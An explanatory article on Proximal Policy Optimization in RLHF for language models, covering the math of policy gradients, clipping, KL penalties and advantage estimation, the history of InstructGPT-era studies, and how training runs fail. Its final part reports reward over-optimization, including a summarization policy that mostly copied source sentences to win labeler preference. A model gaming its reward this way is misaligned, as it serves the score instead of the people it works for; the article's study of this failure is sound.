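# PPO as a baseline for language model alignment, and why its instability matters in text generation

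## What is PPO, and how can writing text be treated as a series of actions?

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score instead of from worked examples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), date the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models from 2022, when OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO then trains the language model to earn high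 scores from the reward model.

PPO and a close relative, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), still dominate training pipelines, according to Yang and colleagues. PPO has a reputation for being hard to run. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) lists the amount of computing it needs and its sensitivity to tuning among its known problems.

### Text generation as a decision process

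Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the learner is in some state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which may be zero, and a transition rule determines the next state. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

A language model fits this description fairly naturally. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling software picks one token according to those probabilities. Yang and colleagues describe the correspondence roughly as follows.

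| Decision process | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State $s_t$ | The prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far |
| Action | The next token, $y_t$ |
| Transition | Append the token to the text |
| Policy $\pi_\theta$ | The language model, with weights $\theta$ |
| Reward | Usually zero until the response ends, then one score |
| Episode | One response, up to an end marker or a length limit |

Suppose the prompt is "Is ice cold?" and the model answers with three tokens: "Yes", a full stop and the end marker. The first state is the prompt alone, the second is the prompt plus "Yes", and so on. The first two actions receive no reward. After the third, the reward model gives the complete answer a reward of, say, 0.9.

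Two things set this apart from the problems that reinforcement learning grew up on. The transitions contain no chance at all. A robot that pushes off with one leg may slip, but a model that picks "Yes" always finds "Yes" at the end of its text, so all the randomness sits in the policy. And the reward comes late. A single number has to serve as feedback on what may be hundreds of separate choices. (RLHF usually adds a small charge at each token for drifting from the original model, the KL penalty.)

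Because the reward comes late, language model training also uses a different discount factor $\gamma$ from robotics. In robotics, a $\gamma$ slightly below 1 makes early rewards count for more than distant ones; the original PPO experiments used 0.99. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that language model training almost always sets $\gamma = 1$, because the score judges the finished response and there is no principled reason to shrink the credit of its early tokens. Lambert expects discounting may matter again for agents that call tools and browse the web, where one step has real consequences for the next.

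### The whole response as one action

We can also describe text generation more simply as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context, the entire response is one action, and the episode ends after one reward. The model's probability for a response is still the product of its token probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, but the set of possible actions is now enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens.

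Researchers disagree about whether generating a response is better described as a single action or a series of actions. Ahmadian and colleagues favour the single action because only complete responses are scored and, since the transitions are deterministic, the intermediate states add nothing to the problem. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise argues that the usual assumptions reduce the token-level process to a bandit problem, in which the whole response is one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by analysing the gradient. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a bandit policy maps prompts to whole sentences and ignores how the model produces them token by token. Its token-level formulation also allows token-level rewards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main advantage of the bandit formulation is that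 there are no unknown dynamics to explore, and its drawback is sparse feedback.

The two descriptions lead to the same gradient if the only reward comes at the end and every token in a response gets the same weight, as the derivation below shows. The gradients differ once the algorithm gives tokens different amounts of credit, as PPO does.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether assigning credit to each token helps. They compared a method that treats the whole response as one action with a close counterpart that treats each token as an action, and had GPT-4 judge each method's outputs against reference responses. On a summarization task, the single-action method won 70.7% of comparisons and the token-level method won 70.4%. On a dialogue dataset, the single-action method won 37.9% against 36.4% with one base model, and 55.3% against 52.3% with another. Token-level credit therefore brought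 no improvement in that setting, though the texts were limited to 512 tokens. The result may not hold for long chains of reasoning, where Yang and colleagues note that some researchers argue for token-level credit.

### The policy gradient

Training needs to know which way to change the weights so that the expected reward rises. For one prompt, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

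$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Nobody can compute a sum with $10^{470}$ terms. The way out is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient back into an average over responses that the model itself produces:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

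An average can be estimated from samples. And because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

In practice this means sampling a response, scoring it, and making each of its tokens more likely in proportion to the score. The REINFORCE method does little else. For a general decision process, the derivation also includes transition probabilities, but they drop out because they do not depend on the weights.

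The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If all responses score between 10 and 11, every sampled response gets a strong push upward, even the mediocre ones, and only the small differences between the pushes distinguish better responses from worse ones. The standard remedy is to weight each token by $R - b$ instead of $R$, where the baseline $b$ is a guess at the expected reward in that state.

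It may seem that subtracting something from the reward must distort the result. It doesn't, provided that the baseline does not depend on which token the software drew. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, gives the proof line by line. The baseline's contribution to the expected gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

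Probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient, and the baseline cancels.

A toy example shows how much noise a baseline can remove. A model chooses between two tokens, A and B, with probability 0.5 each. A gets a reward of 11 and B gets 10. One weight controls the choice, and raising it favours A. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to that weight is $+0.5$ for A and $-0.5$ for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives a gradient estimate of $+5.5$ and a sample of B gives $-5.0$. The average, $+0.25$, is correct, but each individual estimate is far from it, and half the samples, on average, have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, A gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and B gives $(-0.5) \times (-0.5) = 0.25$, so every sample gives the exact gradient. In real cases, a baseline reduces noise in the same way but doesn't remove all of it.

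The advantage, written $A_t$, is how much better an action turned out than expected at that point. It is estimated as the reward minus the expected reward. In PPO, a second trained network, the value model, predicts the expected reward.

### Reusing samples from an older policy

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current model, so after a single update the old samples no longer strictly match the model. Generating text is slow, so discarding each batch after one step is wasteful. Training systems therefore split a large batch of sampled responses, or rollouts, into smaller portions and take several steps before sampling again.

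To use samples from one distribution for an average over another, statisticians reweight them. If the old policy gave a token probability 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.3, the token turns up in the old data only two-thirds as often as the new policy would produce it, so each occurrence should count 1.5 times. That weight is the probability ratio:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

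Strictly, the correct weight for a whole response is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2025) notes that this product varies too much to be usable, and shows that weighting each token by its own ratio is a first-order approximation to it. If each ratio is $1 + \delta_t$ with $\delta_t$ very small, the product is close to $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$. For a response of 500 tokens whose ratios are all 1.0001, the product and the approximation are both about 1.05. If the ratios are all 1.02, the product is about 20,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but the example shows why the method only works while the new policy stays close to the old one.

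### What the trust region was meant to guarantee

In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) gave a mathematical answer to how close a new policy should stay to the old one. Their algorithm, TRPO, is PPO's direct predecessor. It uses a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's return from the old policy's data. At the old policy, the surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. However, this alone does not determine how small the step must be.

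Their main theorem supplies the missing bound. Measure the change between two policies by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and let $\alpha$ be its largest value over all states. Then

$$\text{true return} \;\ge\; \text{surrogate} - \frac{4 M \gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha^2$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute advantage. The right-hand side equals the true return when the policy has not changed. So if an update raises the right-hand side, the true return must rise by at least as much, and a training run that always does this can never get worse. The set of policies near enough to the old one for its data to remain a reliable guide is the trust region.

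The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, the factor in front of $\alpha^2$ is 39,600, so moving 1% of the probability in a single state already incurs a penalty of 3.96. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the steps would be very small. The working version of TRPO replaces the proven bound with a heuristic, maximizing the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions.

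The original formula fails for text because $\gamma = 1$ makes the denominator zero. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive a replacement with a penalty of $2\xi T(T-1)\alpha^2$, where $T$ is the maximum length of the response and $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. At 1,000 tokens and rewards no larger than 1, shifting one-thousandth of the probability gives a penalty of about 2, which is the entire range of the reward. They also give a version based on the average change per token, which is tighter for long responses. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that treats the whole response as one action. Length is not in that formula, but it still affects the bound because the divergence adds up over the tokens.

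### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO also needs second-order information about the objective, which is costly for large networks. PPO keeps the aim and replaces the constraint with a rule that takes a few lines of code. For each token it maximizes

$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

averaged over the batch. The clip function leaves the ratio alone inside the interval and replaces it with the nearest endpoint outside. With the common choice $\epsilon = 0.2$, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The table works through two ratios outside it, for an advantage of $+1$ and of $-1$.

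| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| $+1$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the probability |
| $-1$ | 1.3 | $-1.3$ | $-1.2$ | $-1.3$ | Lowers the probability |
| $-1$ | 0.7 | $-0.7$ | $-0.8$ | $-0.8$ | None |

When the clipped term is the minimum, it is a constant, so its gradient is zero. This happens in the first and last rows, where a good token is already 30% more likely than before, or a bad one 30% less likely. In the middle rows, the token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. This can easily happen because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that raises some probabilities will lower others. The minimum in these rows is the unclipped term, whose gradient pushes the probability back. With clipping alone, the gradient would be zero in all four rows, and the objective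 would not correct a probability that had moved the wrong way.

Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further out, but it does not pull the ratio back, and updates driven by other tokens can still move it further. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, rather than on the policy's performance. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the form of PPO that most people use loses TRPO's guarantee of improvement. Clipping also depends only on the sampled token and not on the rest of the vocabulary, which Qi and colleagues consider a serious fault for language models.

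Clipping does nothing at the start of a batch. Before the first update, the new policy is the same as the old one, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient of $r_t A_t$ is $A_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, the ordinary policy gradient. A ratio can leave the clipping interval only after the policy has changed. Lambert writes that one to four gradient steps per batch is common, and with a single step clipping would never have an effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their RLHF runs, and that turning it off did no harm.

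All this assumes that the program that samples the text and the program that trains the model compute the same probabilities from the same weights. They are usually separate programs, and their probabilities differ slightly. Zheng and colleagues therefore split the ratio between the trained policy and the sampling policy into two factors, one for the difference between the programs and one for how much the policy has changed since sampling. If the first factor is not 1, the full ratio also differs from 1 before training on the batch begins.

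### What PPO was designed for

Schulman and colleagues developed PPO on problems very different from text. They chose the clipping rule by comparing variants on seven simulated robot tasks, where actions are continuous quantities. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units that started from random weights, and training made ten passes over each batch. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82 and the best variant with a KL penalty scored 0.74. With neither safeguard, the score was $-0.39$, though it fell below zero only because of one task, a running cheetah.

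"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" then tests PPO on 49 Atari games, where the player chooses from a small set of joystick moves. PPO had the best score in 30 games when scores were averaged over all of training, a measure that rewards fast learning. By the end of training, a rival method, ACER, led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO's advantage was that it did about as well as more complicated methods with much less code.

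A language model has tens of thousands of possible actions at each step, but it can already write when reinforcement learning begins. Ahmadian and colleagues think this pretraining matters more than the number of actions, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. They therefore expect the destructive updates that PPO was built to prevent to be rare.

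## How is a language model trained with PPO, step by step?

PPO usually starts from a pretrained model that has also learned to imitate example responses through supervised fine-tuning. In each training cycle, the language model generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model's weights. This cycle repeats a few thousand times. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters on a million sampled summaries in batches of 256, or about 3,900 cycles.

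### The four models

| Model | What it does | Do its weights change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the responses | Yes |
| Value model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished response | No |

The policy and the reference model start out as identical copies of the supervised model. To make the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it on human comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

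$$-\log \sigma\big(S(x, y_w) - S(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $S$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. Only differences matter here, so developers can shift all the scores by a constant. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

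The value model also outputs a single number, but at every token of the response. Stiennon and colleagues initialized it with the reward model's weights. They kept it separate from the policy because, in a shared network, its updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

If the four models have 7 billion parameters each, their weights take up about 56 GB in 16-bit precision, according to Lambert's *Lecture 4*, before counting the gradients and optimizer data. The models can differ in size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which also provided the starting weights for the value model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but its training was less stable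 and PPO would have needed far more computing resources.

### One iteration

A full cycle goes as follows.

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, typically a few hundred to a thousand, and the policy generates a response to each.
2. The reward model scores every finished response.
3. The software stores the log-probability of each sampled token under the policy and under the reference model, along with the value model's prediction at that point.
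4. It turns the single score into a reward for every token, by subtracting a KL charge at each one and adding the score at the last.
5. From these rewards and the stored predictions, it computes an advantage for each token and a target for the value model.
6. It splits the batch into minibatches and updates the policy and the value model on each, often going through the whole batch several times.
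7. It discards the batch, and the updated policy generates the next one.

The scores, advantages and stored log-probabilities stay fixed for the whole batch. During the updates, the software recomputes only the current policy's log-probabilities and value predictions. The "old policy" in PPO's probability ratio does not have to be a fifth model in memory, because the ratio needs only its stored log-probabilities for the sampled tokens.

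Lambert says two to six passes over a batch is typical, and warns that after about six the policy has moved too far from the one that produced the data. Four passes over a batch split into four minibatches make 16 updates, and clipping can take effect from the second update.

### From one score to a reward for every token

The KL penalty compares the policy's probability for each sampled token with the reference model's. Let $k_t$ be the difference between the two log-probabilities when the response was sampled:

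$$k_t = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

If $S$ is the reward model's score and $T$ is the position of the last token, the reward at each token is

$$R_t = \begin{cases} -\beta k_t & \text{if } t < T \\ S - \beta k_t & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how expensive it is to move away from the reference model. (The capital $R_t$ is a reward here, while the small $r_t$ remains the probability ratio.)

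Suppose the prompt is "Is ice cold?" and the policy answers "Yes it is", followed by the end marker. The reward model scores the answer 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Token | Policy | Reference | $k_t$ | Reward $R_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.223 | −0.022 |
| it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.405 | −0.041 |
| End marker | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.000 |

The penalty applies to "Yes" and "is", because the policy now gives them a higher probability than the reference model does. It reduces the total reward from 1 to 0.937. If the policy had given a token a lower probability than the reference model did, $k_t$ would have been negative and would have slightly increased the reward. The average of $k_t$ over many samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

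Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to explore different responses instead of settling on one, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also treated the penalty as part of the task. They asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

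Ziegler and colleagues also give the policy that would maximize this combined reward exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the reference model with its responses reweighted by their scores. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring one 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 150 times as likely when $\beta = 0.02$. PPO only approaches the ideal policy. In a test with a small model and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO was still well short of it after two million sampled continuations, though further training closed most of the gap.

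### From rewards to advantages

The software combines these rewards with the value model's predictions to get an advantage for each token. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction just before token $t$, with $V$ set to zero after the response ends. The temporal-difference residual measures the surprise at a single token:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the residual at a token is the reward at that token plus the change in predicted future reward. A positive residual means the expected total reward rose after the token was added.

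A single residual depends heavily on the value model being right. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a formula, GAE, that also counts the residuals of later tokens, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\, \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

In practice the software works backwards from the last token, using $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$.

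In the example, suppose the value model predicts 0.5 before the response begins, 0.6 after "Yes", 0.4 after "Yes it" and 0.7 after "Yes it is".

| Token | $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | $A_t$ with $\lambda = 1$ | $A_t$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| it | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| End marker | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

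With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel out, so a token's advantage is the total reward from that token onwards minus the prediction just before it. For the token "it", the advantage is $0.96 - 0.6 = 0.36$. The fall in the prediction from 0.6 to 0.4 doesn't affect this result, and the advantage is positive because the response went on to earn a high score.

With $\lambda = 0$, only the token's own residual would count, so the advantage of "it" would be −0.20, and training would make the word less likely even though the answer was good. "Yes it" may have been a poor start, as the value model predicted, and the later tokens may have made up for it, or the prediction may have been wrong. The choice of $\lambda$ determines how much training relies on such predictions.

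With $\lambda = 0.95$, each residual loses 5% of its weight for every step between it and the token in question. For "Yes", the sum is

$$0.08 + 0.95 \times (-0.20) + 0.9025 \times 0.26 + 0.857 \times 0.30 \approx 0.38$$

The result is lower than the 0.44 for $\lambda = 1$ because the positive residuals come mostly at the end, where they get less weight. The end marker has no later residuals, so its advantage is the same in both columns.

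A high $\lambda$ makes the estimates noisier, since the advantage of an early token depends on every random choice that followed, while a low $\lambda$ makes them steadier but more affected by the value model's errors. The effect of $\lambda = 0.95$ is small over four tokens but grows quickly with length. At the first token of a 48-token summary, the last residual keeps only 9% of its weight, and at a distance of 100 tokens it keeps 0.6%. In a long response, the final score therefore affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the value model, which is one reason its errors matter so much there.

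Many implementations then normalize the advantages across the batch so that they average zero. A positive advantage can become negative if it is below the batch average.

### Updating the policy and the value model

The software updates the policy with the clipped objective described earlier. All four advantages in the example are positive, so the update pushes toward making all four tokens more likely. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, "Yes" stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises from 0.5 to above 0.6.

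The value model needs a target to learn from. The software adds the advantage back to the old prediction:

$$\hat{G}_t = A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets in the example are 0.88, 0.92, 0.94 and 1.00. The value model had predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, so it learns to expect more from responses like this one. The basic loss is the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2$. Many PPO implementations clip this as well:

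$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2} \max\Big[\big(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2,\; \big(V_{\text{clip}}(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $V_{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, clipped to within $\epsilon_v$ of the old one. Take the prediction before "is", which started at 0.4 and has a target of 0.94. If earlier updates have raised it to 0.7 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2, the clipped prediction is 0.6. This is further from the target than 0.7, so its error is the maximum. Small changes to the new prediction leave the clipped one at 0.6, so the gradient is zero and this token no longer raises the prediction in this batch.

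The total loss is the policy loss plus a coefficient times the value loss. According to Lambert, the coefficient is usually between 0.5 and 1. The KL penalty is already part of the rewards, so the loss has no separate term for it.

### Two anchors: the reference model and the previous policy

PPO for language models limits changes to the policy in two ways. The KL penalty compares the policy with a reference model that stays fixed throughout training. Clipping compares it with the version that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with each batch.

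Clipping slows the policy's movement within a batch, but only the KL penalty discourages it from drifting far over many batches. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4, and three successive batches each raise the policy's probability by 20%, the most that clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ rewards. The probability rises to 0.48, then 0.58, then 0.69. The ratio resets to 1 at the start of each batch, so clipping does not limit the total increase, which is now 73%. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it now subtracts 0.055 from the reward each time the policy produces the token.

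The software calculates the KL penalty once per batch, from the probabilities at the time of sampling, so the penalty and the resulting advantages stay fixed during the updates on that batch. A token's advantage also reflects the penalties on later tokens. In the example, the 0.041 penalty at "is" therefore lowers the advantage of "Yes" too.

The term "trust region" can blur the difference between two constraints. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write that KL penalties keep the policy within the "trust region" of the supervised model, which stays fixed during training. In TRPO, the trust region surrounds the latest policy and moves with it. A policy can therefore satisfy either constraint while violating the other.

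Some training runs use only one of the two anchors. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common as developers have moved from human feedback to verifiable rewards, such as whether a math answer is correct, and that many set-ups for reasoning tasks don't use them.

### How four studies established the recipe

Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues at OpenAI developed this procedure in three studies between 2019 and 2022. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied a similar method to a conversational assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

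| Study | Policy size (parameters) | KL coefficient $\beta$ | A main human-preference result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million | 0.03 or 0.1 for summaries, adjusted automatically for style tasks | 88% (positive style) and 86% (descriptive style) over the original model |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 0.05 | 61% over human-written summaries (1.3 billion) |
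| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | 0.02 | 85% over GPT-3 (175 billion) |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | 0.001 | About 57% over hired writers |

The percentages are not comparable because each study chose a different opponent. Comparing the KL coefficients also takes care, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have a variance of 1, while the three later studies used scores whose differences translate directly into predicted preferences. Among those three later studies, the coefficient fell by a factor of 50.

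Ziegler and colleagues worked with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For the style tasks, the policy continued a passage of fiction by 24 tokens, and 5,000 human comparisons were enough for the results in the table. Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended with very different KL divergences from the reference model, so for these tasks they set a target of 10 nats for positive style and 6 for descriptive style. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The software raised or lowered $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to reach the target.

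Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. People preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers had not judged the kind of quality the researchers had in mind. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and it is quick to check. The researchers also blamed collecting comparisons continuously during training, which made it hard to catch poor labeling in time.

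Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected comparisons in large batches and trained the labelers more closely. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). PPO used $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and four passes over each batch. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy did better than a supervised model ten times its size, whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones only 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Training that policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days.

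Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. For each reward-model prompt, labelers ranked four to nine responses, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs of responses.

PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective:

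$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The new term, weighted by $\kappa$, is ordinary language-model training on pretraining text. Adding it greatly reduced the drops in performance on those tests and made little difference to the labelers' preferences. This variant is called PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it.

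The 85% in the table overstates PPO's contribution, because the plain GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a better measure of PPO's contribution.

Bai and colleagues skipped supervised training on human demonstrations. They started from a model they had trained to behave as if it had been given a prompt describing a good assistant. About once a week, they used their latest policies to collect new comparisons, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. To check whether the newer data helped, they trained two policies on the same number of comparisons, one on only the original data and one on a mixture that included newer data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and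 colleagues advise caution about the 57% result against hired writers, since the test was not adversarial and may not represent real use.

They also thought that their KL penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so with $\beta = 0.001$ the penalty was usually less than 0.1. A difference of 0.1 in score changes a predicted preference only from 50% to 52.5%. Even with such a small penalty, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained that when the policy moves a small distance from its starting point, the reward changes approximately in proportion to that distance and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the divergence.

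Bai and colleagues cut some unstable runs short, and they left a 3-billion-parameter coding model out of one experiment because they had trouble training it stably. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilize. The researchers think this is probably because almost all the reward model's training data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so text from much smaller models was unlike what it was trained on. If they are right, this instability came from the reward model's data rather than from PPO's update rule.

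## What does a failing PPO run do to the text, and why does that matter for alignment?

A PPO run can fail in two ways. In a training collapse, the optimizer fails. The reward rises for a while and then falls, and the text often becomes repetitive or meaningless. In reward over-optimization, the optimizer works but the reward is flawed, so the score keeps rising while people like the responses less.

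Researchers often use "instability" for both. For example, *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists length bias and reward collapse together as signs of unstable RLHF. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Smaller or better-controlled updates may prevent a collapse, but they don't correct a flawed reward, and a more reliable optimizer may exploit that flaw more consistently.

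### Telling the two failures apart

| Measurement | Training collapse | Reward over-optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Rises, then falls sharply | Keeps rising |
| KL divergence from the reference model | May jump suddenly | Usually grows steadily |
| Entropy | May fall to almost zero or shoot up | No characteristic pattern |
| Response length | May suddenly hit the limit | May drift upward |
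| Held-out judgements | Fall together with the reward | Fall while the reward rises |

A developer can tell the two failures apart with any confidence only by reading the first and last rows together. The held-out judgements have to come from people, or from an automatic judge that played no part in training. A developer who watches only the reward will notice a collapse but can miss over-optimization, because its reward curve looks like that of a successful run.

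*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small GRPO training runs, sorts failures similarly. When the reward rises but evaluation results fall, Verma recommends checking the components of the reward and auditing the model's behaviour. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends first checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length.

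These signs show what went wrong but not why. Bai and colleagues suspected that their reward model's training data had made small policies unstable, so a flaw in the reward can also contribute to a collapse.

### Collapses without a known cause

*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023) tested PPO on eight tasks that take many turns of text, including mazes, chess and guessing games. In some runs, mainly in the maze, the policy improved briefly and then collapsed, and the researchers could not explain why. They adjusted the KL penalty and, for some tasks, added a loss that rewards imitation of example data.

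On their scale, 50 is the average return in the example data and 100 is the maximum. In a maze where the model is told its position, PPO scored 79.7, while ILQL, a method that learns from stored data, scored 99.9. With the position hidden, PPO scored 42.4, below the 53.1 of a model that only imitated the examples. But PPO did best in chess endgames, scoring 77.5 against 50.2 for the next best method.

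One possible cause is that the value model shared a network with the policy. Stiennon and colleagues had kept the two separate to protect the policy. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, since the successful endgame policy used the same design.

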